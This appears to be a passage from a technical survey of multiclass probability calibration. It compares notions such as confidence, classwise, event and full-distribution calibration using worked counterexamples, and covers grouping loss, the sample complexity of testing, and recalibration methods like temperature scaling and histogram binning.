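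In both examples, the failures occur at confidences below one half, as they must, because an outcome with a probability above 0.5 is always the top answer. For example, the pictures for which cat gets 0.7 are exactly those for which the top answer is cat with confidence 0.7, so the classwise and top-label checks use the same pictures. Classwise calibration therefore guarantees top-label calibration, and with it confidence calibration, for all confidences above one half. Silva Filho and colleagues call the exceptions rare, which is fair for an accurate image classifier, since nearly all its confidences are high. But a forecaster who faces many plausible outcomes may seldom have a confidence above one half.

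### A disputed ordering

Several publications nevertheless rank the errors in a fixed order. Gruber and Buettner state as part of a theorem that the classwise error is always at least as large as the confidence error, and that if the classwise error is zero, so is the confidence error. The cat-and-dog forecasts contradict both statements, because their classwise error is 0 and their confidence error is 0.05. Gruber and Buettner's use of a sum doesn't change this, because a sum of zeros is zero.

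The mistake is in one step of the proof. It starts from P(Y = k | f_k) = f_k, which holds for every fixed outcome k, and substitutes the top answer c for k to obtain P(Y = c | h) = h, where h is the confidence. But the first equation averages over all cases in which k gets a given probability, including those in which another outcome has a higher one, while the second averages only over top answers. The proof of the inequality makes the same substitution. The rest of the ranking is still correct, so the error of the whole vector is at least as large as both the classwise error and the confidence error. The disputed inequality also holds if every confidence is above one half and the classwise error is a sum.

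The inequality can fail even on ordinary data if the classwise errors are averaged, as is more usual, instead of summed. In Silva Filho and colleagues' thirty cases, the confidence error is 0.212, which is more than the average classwise error of 0.179 but less than the sum of 0.536.

Confidence calibration, which concerns only the top answer, and classwise calibration do not imply each other, but the claim that confidence calibration is weaker has still spread. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations for testing medical image analysis that Buettner co-authored, presents the ordering as intuitive and calls confidence calibration the weakest of the three conditions. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* repeated in 2025 that it was known to be the weakest. Silva Filho and colleagues describe confidence,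 classwise and full-distribution calibration as "increasingly stronger" in their main text and give their counterexample in a footnote to the same sentence. Huang and colleagues make the safer claim that confidence and classwise calibration are both weaker than calibration of the whole vector.

### Rare outcomes in a long list

A small classwise error can be misleading when there are many outcomes. The stated probabilities sum to one, and so do the true frequencies, so the errors cannot total more than 2, and their average over L outcomes cannot exceed 2/L. With a thousand outcomes, a classifier that is always certain and always wrong has a classwise error of only 0.002.

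Gupta and Ramdas's measurements show this effect. For a ResNet-50, the top-label error was 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and 0.118 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The average classwise error fell from 0.0046 to 0.0022, as if calibration had improved. Multiplying these averages by the number of classes gives sums of 0.046 and 0.22, an almost fivefold increase that matches the rise in top-label error.

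Using the sum removes this distortion, but it still measures errors in percentage points, so a large relative error on a rare outcome adds little to the total. Suppose a diagnostic program gives a rare disease a probability of 0.001 for every patient, and one patient in a hundred has it. The program understates the risk tenfold, but the gap is only 0.009. A common condition with a stated probability of 0.50 and a true frequency of 0.51 adds more to the classwise error, 0.01, although that error would harm hardly any patients.

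Nixon and colleagues have a different concern, which is that with many classes, most of the probabilities in a forecast vector are tiny and can "wash out the calibration score". They suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. That makes the score more sensitive to the second and third answers, but a threshold of 0.01 would remove the rare disease from the check.

Checking each class's calibration separately avoids both problems, and Maier-Hein and colleagues consider it crucial when an outcome's importance is out of proportion to its frequency. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) did this for programs that identify birds in recordings. A recording can contain several species, so the probabilities need not sum to one, but whether each species is present is still a yes-or-no question. Two models, Perch v2 and ConvNeXt-BS, were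 underconfident about both common and rare species. The calibration of two others, AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE, differed more between the groups, and at low probabilities they were more overconfident about the rare species.

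## Calibration of the whole distribution

The checks so far each take one number from the forecast vector, such as the confidence, the chance of snow or the chance of "cat or dog", and compare it with what happened. Full-distribution calibration compares the whole vector. If f is the forecaster's vector and p is a particular list of probabilities, it requires

P(Y = k | f = p) = p_k, for every outcome k and every vector p that the forecaster uses.

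Days with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for dry, rain and snow form one group, and days with the forecast (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) form another. Within each group, the observed frequencies of the three outcomes must match the forecast probabilities.

This requirement has more names than the others. Gopalan and colleagues call it canonical calibration, Resin and colleagues call it auto-calibration, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues call a forecaster that meets it "reliable", as meteorologists do. Other papers call it "strong", "joint" or "distribution" calibration, but Resin and colleagues use "distribution calibration" for a more general requirement that conditions on any chosen summary of the forecast.

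### Why it implies the weaker notions

Suppose a fully calibrated forecaster gives snow a 10 per cent chance in two kinds of forecast, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and issues them equally often. It rains after 30 per cent of the first kind and 70 per cent of the second, so it rains on half of these days overall. The average stated chance of rain is also one half. The same holds for every outcome and for any summary T of the forecast vector:

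P(Y = k | T(f)) = E[ P(Y = k | f) | T(f) ] = E[ f_k | T(f) ].

The first step expresses a group's overall frequency as the average of the frequencies in its parts. The second uses full calibration to replace each of those frequencies with the stated probability.

The weaker notions follow from different choices of T. If T is the stated chance of snow, every forecast in a group gives snow the same probability s, so the average is s and the forecaster is classwise calibrated. If T is the total probability of a set of outcomes, adding the equation over the set gives event calibration. If T is the top answer together with its confidence, the result is top-label calibration, which implies confidence calibration. If T is a constant, all forecasts fall in one group, and the equation requires only that each outcome's overall frequency equal its average stated probability, which Resin and colleagues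 call marginal calibration.

### Six forecasts that pass every weaker check

The converse fails. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with three outcomes and six forecasts, which the forecaster issues equally often.

| Forecast | Stated | True frequencies | Top answer | How often correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) | 2 | 0.7 |
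| C | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 3 | 0.6 |
| D | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| E | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 1 | 0.7 |
| F | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 1 | 0.5 |

The confidence is always 0.6, and the last column averages 0.6, so the forecaster is confidence calibrated. It is also top-label calibrated, because outcome 3 occurs 60 per cent of the time in both forecasts where it is the top answer, while outcomes 1 and 2 each occur 70 per cent of the time in one such forecast and 50 per cent in the other, averaging 60 per cent.

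For classwise calibration, the forecasts have to be grouped by the probability they give to each outcome:

| Outcome | True frequencies when given 0.1 | When given 0.3 | When given 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (A), 0 (B) | 0.2 (C), 0.4 (D) | 0.7 (E), 0.5 (F) |
| 2 | 0.2 (C), 0 (E) | 0.2 (A), 0.4 (F) | 0.7 (B), 0.5 (D) |
| 3 | 0.1 (D), 0.1 (F) | 0.3 (B), 0.3 (E) | 0.6 (A), 0.6 (C) |

Every pair averages to the stated value. The forecaster is also event calibrated, because there are only three outcomes. It even passes the check on each named second and third answer, since the second answer always gets 0.3 and the third always gets 0.1.

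Yet all six vectors are wrong. Each has the exact probability for outcome 3, but puts 0.1 too much on one of the other two outcomes and 0.1 too little on the other.

These errors can cost money. Suppose a bet pays 1 if outcome 1 occurs, loses 1 if outcome 2 does, pays nothing if outcome 3 does, and has a fee of 0.15. Under the forecast, its expected value is p₁ − p₂ − 0.15, so someone who trusts the forecasts accepts it after C, E and F.

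| Forecast | Expected profit | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.05 | 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.15 = −0.15 |
| E | 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.7 − 0 − 0.15 = 0.55 |
| F | 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 | 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.15 = −0.05 |

Counting the three refused bets as zero, the bettor expects to earn 0.55/6, or about 0.092 per forecast, but earns only 0.35/6, or about 0.058. Two of the three accepted bets lose money on average. Someone who knew the true frequencies would accept the bet only after E and would earn about 0.092 per forecast.

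Event calibration doesn't prevent these losses because the bet's value depends on the difference between two probabilities, not their sum. The losses also depend on the bettor being able to choose when to bet. Someone who took the bet after every forecast would lose 0.15 per forecast on average, exactly as the forecasts imply, because the errors cancel over all six. With full calibration, the expected and actual average payoffs would match for any bet and any rule for accepting it that uses only the forecast.

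### The map of implications

Resin and colleagues worked out which notions of calibration imply which others, and found a counterexample for each implication that fails. Their notions include modal calibration, which requires each top answer to be the most frequent outcome, and event calibration, which they call "full threshold calibration". This table covers the seven notions defined so far, with examples mostly from the preceding sections. A forecaster that fails one notion also fails every notion that implies it.

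| A forecaster with | also has | but may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Full-distribution calibration | all the others | – |
| Event calibration | classwise, marginal | confidence and modal calibration (the forty cases of Silva Filho and colleagues) |
| Classwise calibration | marginal | event calibration (cat or dog); confidence and modal calibration (the same forty cases) |
| Top-label calibration | confidence | marginal and modal calibration (a constant forecast of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)) |
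| Confidence calibration | none | top-label calibration (the patients with two diseases); marginal and modal calibration (the same constant forecast) |
| Modal calibration | none | confidence and marginal calibration (certainty about an answer that is right 70 per cent of the time) |
| Marginal calibration | none | classwise, confidence and modal calibration (forecasts from a random sample, described below) |

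Passing several of the weaker checks doesn't add up to full calibration, since the six forecasts pass all of them, including the modal one. With four outcomes, a forecaster can be both classwise and top-label calibrated and still be wrong about every pair of outcomes. Resin and colleagues give this example, again with equally common forecasts:

| Stated | True frequencies | "1 or 2", stated | "1 or 2", true |
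|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The other pairs are miscalibrated too. For example, "1 or 3" occurs 65 per cent of the time when its stated probability is 0.6.

Marginal calibration is weak enough to allow forecasts that are pure noise. Resin and colleagues describe a forecaster who draws a random sample from the correct distribution and reports the fractions found in the sample, which is roughly how weather ensembles and generative neural networks produce probabilities. Suppose each day has a 50 per cent chance of rain, and each evening the forecaster simulates the next day ten times. On about 12 per cent of evenings, exactly seven simulations are rainy and the forecast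 is 70 per cent, but it rains on only half of the following days. The average forecast is 50 per cent, which matches the overall frequency of rain. Larger samples reduce the error in individual forecasts.

### One formula for all of them

The bet can be generalised to a formula that covers each notion. Let a test function w assign a stake w_k(f), between −1 and 1, to each outcome k after each forecast. A stake of 1 on outcome k buys, at a price of f_k, a ticket that pays 1 if k occurs. A negative stake sells such a ticket. If the forecasts are right, these prices are fair and no test function makes a profit or a loss on average. With y_k equal to 1 if k occurs and 0 otherwise, the weighted calibration error for a class W of test functions is

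max over w in W of | E[ Σ_k w_k(f) (y_k − f_k) ] |.

The formula comes from *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), which mainly studies stakes that are polynomials in the stated probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues use the formula to express the earlier notions. Widmann and colleagues proposed a general family of calibration measures in 2019. A forecaster satisfies each notion in the following table exactly when its weighted calibration error is zero for the stakes listed.

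| Notion | Stakes allowed |
|---|---|
| Full-distribution | any stakes that depend on the forecast vector |
| Event | the same stake on every outcome in one set, depending only on the set's total probability |
| Classwise | a stake on one fixed outcome, depending only on its probability |
| Top-label | a stake on the top answer, depending on the answer and the confidence |
| Confidence | a stake on the top answer, depending only on the confidence |
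| Marginal | constant stakes |

For classwise calibration, a bettor might stake 1 on snow whenever its stated chance is 10 per cent, and nothing otherwise. The average profit is the share of such days multiplied by the difference between the frequency of snow on them and 0.1, so it is zero only if snow falls on 10 per cent of those days. The other rows work the same way, with a stake of 1 for one group of forecasts and 0 for all others.

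The bettor's rule for the six forecasts is also a test function, with stakes of (1, −1, 0) after C, E and F and zero after the rest. Its average is (−0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2)/6, or about −0.033, which is the bettor's shortfall from 0.092 to 0.058. If any stakes are allowed, the best test function has positive stakes on each outcome that is more frequent than stated and negative stakes on each that is less frequent. The error is then the average of Σ |r_k − p_k|, where r_k is the true frequency of outcome k after the forecast p. This average is 0.2 for the six forecasts.

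The formula also explains why comparing actual and expected Brier scores is a weaker check than it looks. The expected score is the one forecasters should get if their forecasts are right. For each of the six forecasts it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and the actual average is also 0.54. The two match because the gap between them comes from a test function whose stake on each outcome is proportional to that outcome's stated probability, and classwise calibration makes the profit on all such stakes zero. The same argument works for the log loss, so forecasters can predict both of their average scores exactly while getting every vector wrong.

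Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe partial checks using a "calibration lens", a function that simplifies the forecasting problem. One lens merges all kinds of animals into "animal" and adds their probabilities. Another keeps only whether the top answer was right, and reduces each vector to the confidence and its complement. A fully calibrated forecaster remains calibrated through every lens, by the averaging argument above. A bet made through a lens must have equal stakes on the outcomes the lens merges, and its stakes may depend only on the simplified forecast. The bet on the six forecasts has a different payoff for each outcome, so no lens that merges two outcomes can represent it.

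Lenses also make calibration easier to visualize. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups and plotted the forecasts of LeNet, a small image classifier, inside a triangle. In each region, arrows show how far and in which direction the observed frequencies differ from the average forecast.

### The calibration part of a proper score

The miscalibration term of a proper score, which the first section introduced, measures full calibration. For the Brier score, one line of algebra shows this. If the outcomes after a forecast p have frequencies r, the average score is

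(1 − Σ r_k²) + Σ (p_k − r_k)².

The first part is the refinement term, which is the score the forecaster would have received by stating r. The second part is the miscalibration term. For forecast A they are 0.56 and 0.02. Over all six forecasts they average 0.52 and 0.02, which add up to the total of 0.54.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) splits the refinement term into uncertainty and resolution. A score is strictly proper if only the true distribution attains the best expected value. For every such score, the average equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the base rates, resolution is the improvement available from the differences between forecasts, and reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. In the example, the base rates are one third each, and the average score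 is 0.667 − 0.147 + 0.02.

The reliability term is zero exactly when the forecaster is fully calibrated, because a strictly proper score penalises any difference between p and r. It is therefore positive for the six forecasts, about 0.063 with the log loss, even though their confidence, classwise and event errors are all zero. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, calls errors derived in this way "proper calibration errors".

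Calculating the reliability term requires the true frequency of each outcome for every predicted vector. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to test full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The whole score is easy to calculate, but it also reflects sharpness, and *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) points out that it is not a calibration measure.

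The calibration error of the top answer is much easier to estimate than that of the whole probability vector. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove that the top answer's error also cannot exceed the whole vector's at any level of confidence if both errors use matching measures, such as squared gaps. The usual ECE averages absolute gaps, but they show that only the version with squared gaps is the calibration part of a score of this kind.

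They recommend reporting a proper score for the whole vector alongside any calibration error, and an experiment shows why. They took a widely used thousand-class image classifier, replaced every confidence with the model's average accuracy on held-out images, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. This is close to the "absurd" modification that *JUCAL* describes. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002 and the accuracy stayed at 85 per cent, but the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275 and the log loss from 0.65 to 1.45. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.026 but improved both scores. These totals don't show how much of the worsening comes from miscalibration in the other entries and how much from lost sharpness.

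Chidambaram and Ge also show that it would be a mistake to score only whether the top answer was right. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes always gives a wrong top answer with confidence 0.002 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. The squared error of its confidence is 0.000004, but its full Brier score is about 1.

### Unlike cases with the same forecast

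Resin and colleagues describe full calibration as the strongest notion that refers only to the forecasts and the outcomes. But like the weaker notions, it pools different cases that receive the same forecast. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated program that assigns everyone in a group a 60 per cent chance of cancer. Some could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the rest to one in which only 20 per cent do. If the subgroups are equally large, 60 per cent of the whole group have cancer, as forecast. Both subgroups receive the same vector, so no calibration check on the forecasts can separate them. In the earlier example with two diseases, by contrast, top-label calibration could expose the error because the two kinds of patient received different diagnoses.

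Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the grouping loss. A proper score then has three parts:

average score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if the program gave every person their true probability. With the Brier score, the cancer program has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.32 and an irreducible loss of 0.16. These total 0.48, which is the lowest loss a forecaster could reach using only the program's output. Telling the two subgroups apart would allow a forecaster to reach 0.16.

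The Brier scores of the four weather forecasters in the first section differ only because of grouping loss. If the weather depends only on season and pressure, the loss is 0.13 for the base-rate forecaster, 0.11 for the one who looks at the season, 0.025 for the one who looks at pressure and 0 for the one who looks at both.

A classifier can have perfect calibration and the best possible accuracy and still have grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct such a classifier for two outcomes, and every probability it assigns is wrong. Its accuracy is the best possible because it always predicts the likelier outcome, and it is perfectly calibrated because its errors cancel among cases that receive the same score.

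The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes the true probability for an individual case, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They group cases into bins of similar confidence, divide each bin into regions according to the network's internal representation of the inputs, and compare how often the top answer is right in each region. If cases with confidence 0.7 are right 60 per cent of the time in one region and 80 per cent in another, the confidence can match the average while being wrong for both regions. The method also corrects for chance differences between small regions and for differences that arise only because a bin contains a range of confidences.

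Most of the 15 image classifiers tested, all trained on ordinary photographs, had substantial grouping loss on a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. For one of them, ConvNeXt, the grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss. The classifiers showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics that were absent from its training, but showed no sign of it on familiar ones. Since the method estimates only the minimum grouping loss, the low figures for ordinary photographs and familiar topics do not prove that the loss was small. The image results concern only the top answer, because there were too few pictures of each class to check the classes separately.

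Recalibration did not remove the grouping loss. ConvNeXt's average accuracy then matched its confidence, but the network was still strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. A correction that depends only on the forecast must adjust all cases with the same forecast in the same way.

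## Testing and repairing calibration when there are many outcomes

Recalibration requires an estimate of how often each outcome follows each forecast. With two outcomes and probabilities rounded to tenths, there are 11 possible forecasts, so 10,000 cases give about 900 for each on average. With three outcomes there are 66 possible forecast vectors, and with ten there are 92,378, so 10,000 cases would leave most of them with no data.

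Rounding probabilities to tenths is also too coarse when there are many outcomes. If a hundred outcomes are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.01, which rounds to zero. Finer steps make the number of possible probability vectors grow much faster as outcomes are added. With twenty outcomes and probabilities rounded to twentieths, there are about 69 billion possible vectors.

### Why no test can be quick

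A classifier that is nearly always certain uses only a few of these vectors, so a clever test might hope to avoid most of the work. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no test can do so in general. Their theorem concerns a test that only has to tell perfect calibration from serious failure. It must accept every perfectly calibrated forecaster with probability at least 2/3, and reject with the same probability every forecaster whose distance from calibration is α or more. The distance is the average amount, summed over the outcomes, by which the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. For L outcomes, once L is large enough, the test needs at least

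n ≥ (c/α)^((L−1)/2)

cases, where c is a fixed constant. If α is a quarter of c, for example, the bound is 2^(L−1), and every additional outcome doubles it. The theorem does not give the value of c, so it cannot say how many cases ten outcomes require.

The proof compares two forecasters who both pick their forecasts at random from the same very long list of probability vectors. When the first forecaster gives a vector, the outcomes occur with exactly the probabilities it states, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. For the second, each vector has one fixed outcome, drawn once from that vector's probabilities, so it might always snow after a forecast of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The second forecaster's forecasts are all badly wrong, because the right forecast would give the fixed outcome probability 1.

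The two records look exactly alike until some vector occurs twice, because only a repeated vector can show whether its outcome is fixed. Repeats become likely once the number of cases is near the square root of the length of the list, for the same reason that two people out of 23 probably share a birthday. A list of 92,378 vectors takes about 360 cases, and a list of 69 billion about 309,000. The list in the proof grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and so does its square root. Its vectors also have to lie well apart. If they were close together, small changes could merge neighbours into groups whose average outcomes match a single forecast, and the second forecaster would be nearly calibrated.

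### Projected smooth calibration

Gopalan and colleagues' alternative checks every event, but less exactly. In terms of the bets that define weighted calibration, it limits how abruptly a stake can change with the forecast. The stake on outcome k must have the form φ_k(a_k · f). Here a_k is a list of L weights between −1 and 1, a_k · f is the weighted sum of the stated probabilities, and φ_k is a function with values between −1 and 1 that never changes by more than its input does. The projected smooth calibration error is the largest average profit from such stakes:

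max E[ Σ_k φ_k(a_k · f) (y_k − f_k) ].

If the weights are 1 for cat and dog and 0 for everything else, the weighted sum is the stated chance of "cat or dog". A bettor may raise the stake gradually as this chance rises, but may not jump from staking nothing at 0.499 to staking 1 at 0.5. Gopalan and colleagues show that searching for the best abrupt bet is as hard as finding the plane that best divides noisy data, a problem that has no efficient solution under standard assumptions.

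If the projected smooth error is small, then for every event, the stated probabilities are close to those of some perfectly calibrated forecaster of that event. But there may be no single calibrated forecast vector close to the original, because the calibrated forecasters for different events, such as "cat or dog" and "cat or bird", may be inconsistent with each other.

In the earlier example with four animals, the forecast probability of "cat or dog" was 0.2 too low when it was 0.4 or 0.8, and 0.2 too high when it was 0.6. The best smooth bet is to stake 0.2 at 0.4 and at 0.8, and nothing at 0.6. Its average profit is ¼ × 0.2 × 0.2 + ¼ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, a tenth of the ordinary calibration error (ECE). Smooth errors are therefore on a different scale from ECE and can look harmless next to it.

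The definition also catches some errors that event calibration misses, because the weights can be negative. For the six forecasts that passed every weaker check, the weight on outcome 1 can depend on f₁ − f₂. Weights of 0.3, 0, −0.1, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for A to F satisfy the smoothness rule and contribute 0.08/6, or about 0.013. The opposite weights on outcome 2 contribute the same amount, so the projected smooth error is at least 0.027.

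Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm tests whether the error exceeds α using L^(O(1/α)) cases and steps, where L is the number of outcomes. For a fixed α, this is polynomial in L, whereas the bound for full calibration is exponential. But the exponent grows as α shrinks, and detecting the 0.02 error in the animal example requires an exponent on the order of 50. If only events with a few members matter, the algorithm needs fewer cases and steps, because the size of the largest event replaces L as the base.

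Some of this running time is unavoidable. Gopalan and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about the hardness of certain random logic puzzles, that no algorithm runs in time polynomial in both L and 1/α. They even rule out an exponent of order log^0.99(1/α). That is still far below 1/α, and they leave the right exponent as an open question. A variant that allows only S-shaped stakes lowers the exponent to order log(1/α), but it no longer guarantees that the forecasts of every event are close to calibrated.

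When the algorithm finds a large error, it also returns a profitable bet that shows how to repair the forecasts. Each repair raises the probabilities of outcomes with positive stakes and lowers the others, which reduces the average Brier score. Since that score cannot fall below zero, the repairs must end. Requiring that the score never get worse rules out replacing all the forecasts with the base rates, which is the easy way to calibrate any forecaster.

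### Estimating the error anyway

Measuring error differently is another way to avoid the exponential bound. In *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) sort whole forecast vectors into bins. For each bin and outcome, they define an error e as the gap between forecast and frequency, multiplied by the bin's share of cases. They then combine these errors as (Σ e^p)^(1/p). With p = 1 this is the usual ECE, and as p grows it approaches the largest single error.

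For every p above 1, their algorithm can repair a given forecaster without needing an exponential number of cases. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, reaching a target error of 0.1 takes 40,000 cases at p = 2, 16 million at p = 1.5 and about 10^28 at p = 1.1. The repair either improves the forecasts' Brier score or leaves it almost unchanged.

The drawback is that errors spread thinly over many forecasts hardly count. Suppose a forecaster uses 92,378 vectors equally often and each vector is always followed by one particular outcome, as in the proof above. At p = 2 the error is below 0.005, even though every forecast should have given that outcome probability 1. That figure would mislead a user who sees a different forecast every day.

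Widmann and colleagues' kernel test, from 2019, compares cases in pairs. It takes the error y − f of each case, multiplies the two errors outcome by outcome, and weights the result by a kernel κ, which is large when the two forecasts are similar:

squared kernel error = E[ κ(f, f′) Σ_k (y_k − f_k)(y′_k − f′_k) ].

If the forecaster is fully calibrated, the errors average zero for every forecast, and so the products also average zero. Otherwise, cases with similar forecasts tend to err in the same direction, which makes the average product positive. With a suitable kernel, the average product is zero only if the forecaster is fully calibrated. Averaging the products over all pairs in a sample gives an unbiased estimate of this quantity, which can be used to compute a p-value if the cases are independent.

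This is consistent with the exponential bound. With fixed outcomes drawn at random, only pairs with the same vector contribute on average. For a list of that length, that is one pair in 92,378, so the kernel error is too small to notice. Its size is also hard to interpret because, as *V-ECE* points out, the kernel error is a new quantity rather than an estimate of the usual gap between forecasts and frequencies.

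Other methods estimate that gap directly, by averaging the outcomes after similar forecasts. Popordanoska and colleagues did this in 2022 with a kernel designed for lists of probabilities that sum to one. Their estimate converges to the true error as the data grow, but on a finite sample it depends on how close two forecasts must be to count as similar. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, proposed choosing the estimator that best predicts the products of errors in pairs of held-out cases. Their method assumes that the true frequencies change continuously with the forecast, apart from negligible exceptions.

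The choice of method can matter a lot. They estimated the confidence calibration of a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10 with several methods. The 2022 method had a prediction error of 0.137, compared with about 0.061 for binning and for their own regression methods, and its calibration estimate was far from the others. Their regression methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of cases.

*V-ECE*, from 2026, turns recalibration itself into a measuring instrument. The calibration part of a proper score equals the improvement from the best possible recalibration:

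calibration error = E[ℓ(f, Y)] − min over g of E[ℓ(g(f), Y)],

where ℓ is the score and g is any function that maps one forecast vector to another. One can fit g on part of the data and measure the improvement on the rest. No g does better than the best one, so the estimate is too low on average, never too high. A clearly positive result is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a result near zero may only mean that g failed to learn the pattern.

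With an ordinary proper score, this approach cannot measure the absolute gaps of the usual ECE. *V-ECE* solves the problem with a score that depends on the forecast. In effect, the score gives a weight of 1 to every outcome whose probability g would raise and −1 to every outcome whose probability g would lower. For the six forecasts, these weights recover the full error of 0.2 as long as g moves the probabilities in the right directions, even if it moves them by the wrong amounts. On tasks built from real classifiers with a known true error, this method was the most accurate of five multiclass estimators.

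In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) narrow the question by measuring calibration error relative to a utility function that describes what a particular user wants.

### Repair with a formula

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular in 2017, is still a common starting point for repair. If T is the number that divides the network's raw scores z_k, the new probabilities are

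p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A T above 1 makes the forecasts less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. For example, T = 2 turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). Changing T doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so accuracy stays the same. Analysts usually choose the T with the lowest log loss on held-out data.

Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero shows that, at the best T, the average of Σ_k z_k (y_k − p_k) is zero, so a bettor who stakes the raw scores z_k makes no profit on average. Each notion of calibration requires this of many bets, not just one. Temperature scaling gives full calibration if the network's only fault is that it is uniformly overconfident or underconfident. In general it doesn't guarantee any of the notions of calibration, although in practice it often reduces the confidence error.

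Temperature scaling can even spoil a calibrated top answer. Suppose a forecaster always gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for dry, rain and snow when the frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The forecast for dry weather is exactly right, but snow is more common than forecast, and temperature scaling can raise its probability only by flattening the whole vector. The T that minimises log loss is about 2.3, which cuts the forecast chance of dry weather to 46 per cent. Log loss improves from 1.12 to 1.05, but the confidence error rises from zero to 0.14.

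Vector scaling replaces z_k / T with w_k z_k + b_k, so each outcome has its own multiplier and constant. The constants make each outcome's average probability match its overall frequency on the held-out data, which is marginal calibration. They also let outcomes change rank, so vector scaling would repair the weather forecasts completely. It would also repair the forecasts of the earlier forecaster who says (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7) and overstates the chance of rain by ten points each time. Temperature scaling would leave that forecaster's probabilities unchanged, because the confidence is already right on average.

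Dirichlet scaling, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets every old probability influence every new one:

p′_k ∝ exp( Σ_j W_kj ln p_j + b_k ).

Dirichlet scaling can achieve full calibration if the forecast vectors within each true class follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of numbers that sum to one. However, more flexible methods need more data. With a hundred outcomes, temperature scaling fits one number, vector scaling fits 200, and Dirichlet scaling fits 10,100.

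### Repair by counting

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. For a yes-or-no question, it sorts the held-out cases by their stated probability, divides them into bins of equal size, and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Gupta and Ramdas extend it to several outcomes by turning each notion of calibration into its own set of yes-or-no questions:

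- For confidence calibration there is one question, whether the top answer was right, and all cases go into the same pool.
- Top-label calibration asks the same question separately for each top answer, using only the cases in which the model gave that answer.
- For classwise calibration, the question for each outcome is whether it occurred, and every case counts.

If every bin holds at least m held-out cases, the expected top-label or classwise error after the repair is at most √(1/(2m)), whatever the data look like. The bound is 0.1 with 50 cases per bin and 0.01 with 5,000.

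Gupta and Ramdas tested these repairs in 2022 with 5,000 held-out images. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with classwise errors summed over classes.

| Repair | Top-label error, 10 classes | Top-label error, 100 classes | Classwise error, 10 classes | Classwise error, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.118 | 0.046 | 0.22 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
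| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.035 | 0.20 |
| Dirichlet scaling | 0.019 | 0.322 | 0.035 | 0.66 |
| Binning for each top answer | 0.020 | 0.143 | – | – |
| Binning for each outcome | – | – | 0.028 | 0.16 |
| The same, rescaled to sum to one | 0.018 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.23 |

With a hundred classes, Dirichlet scaling had to fit twice as many parameters as there were held-out images, and it made the forecasts much worse. Binning for each top answer also made them worse. Each answer had about 50 images spread across 15 bins, and with about three images per bin, the guarantee is only about 0.4.

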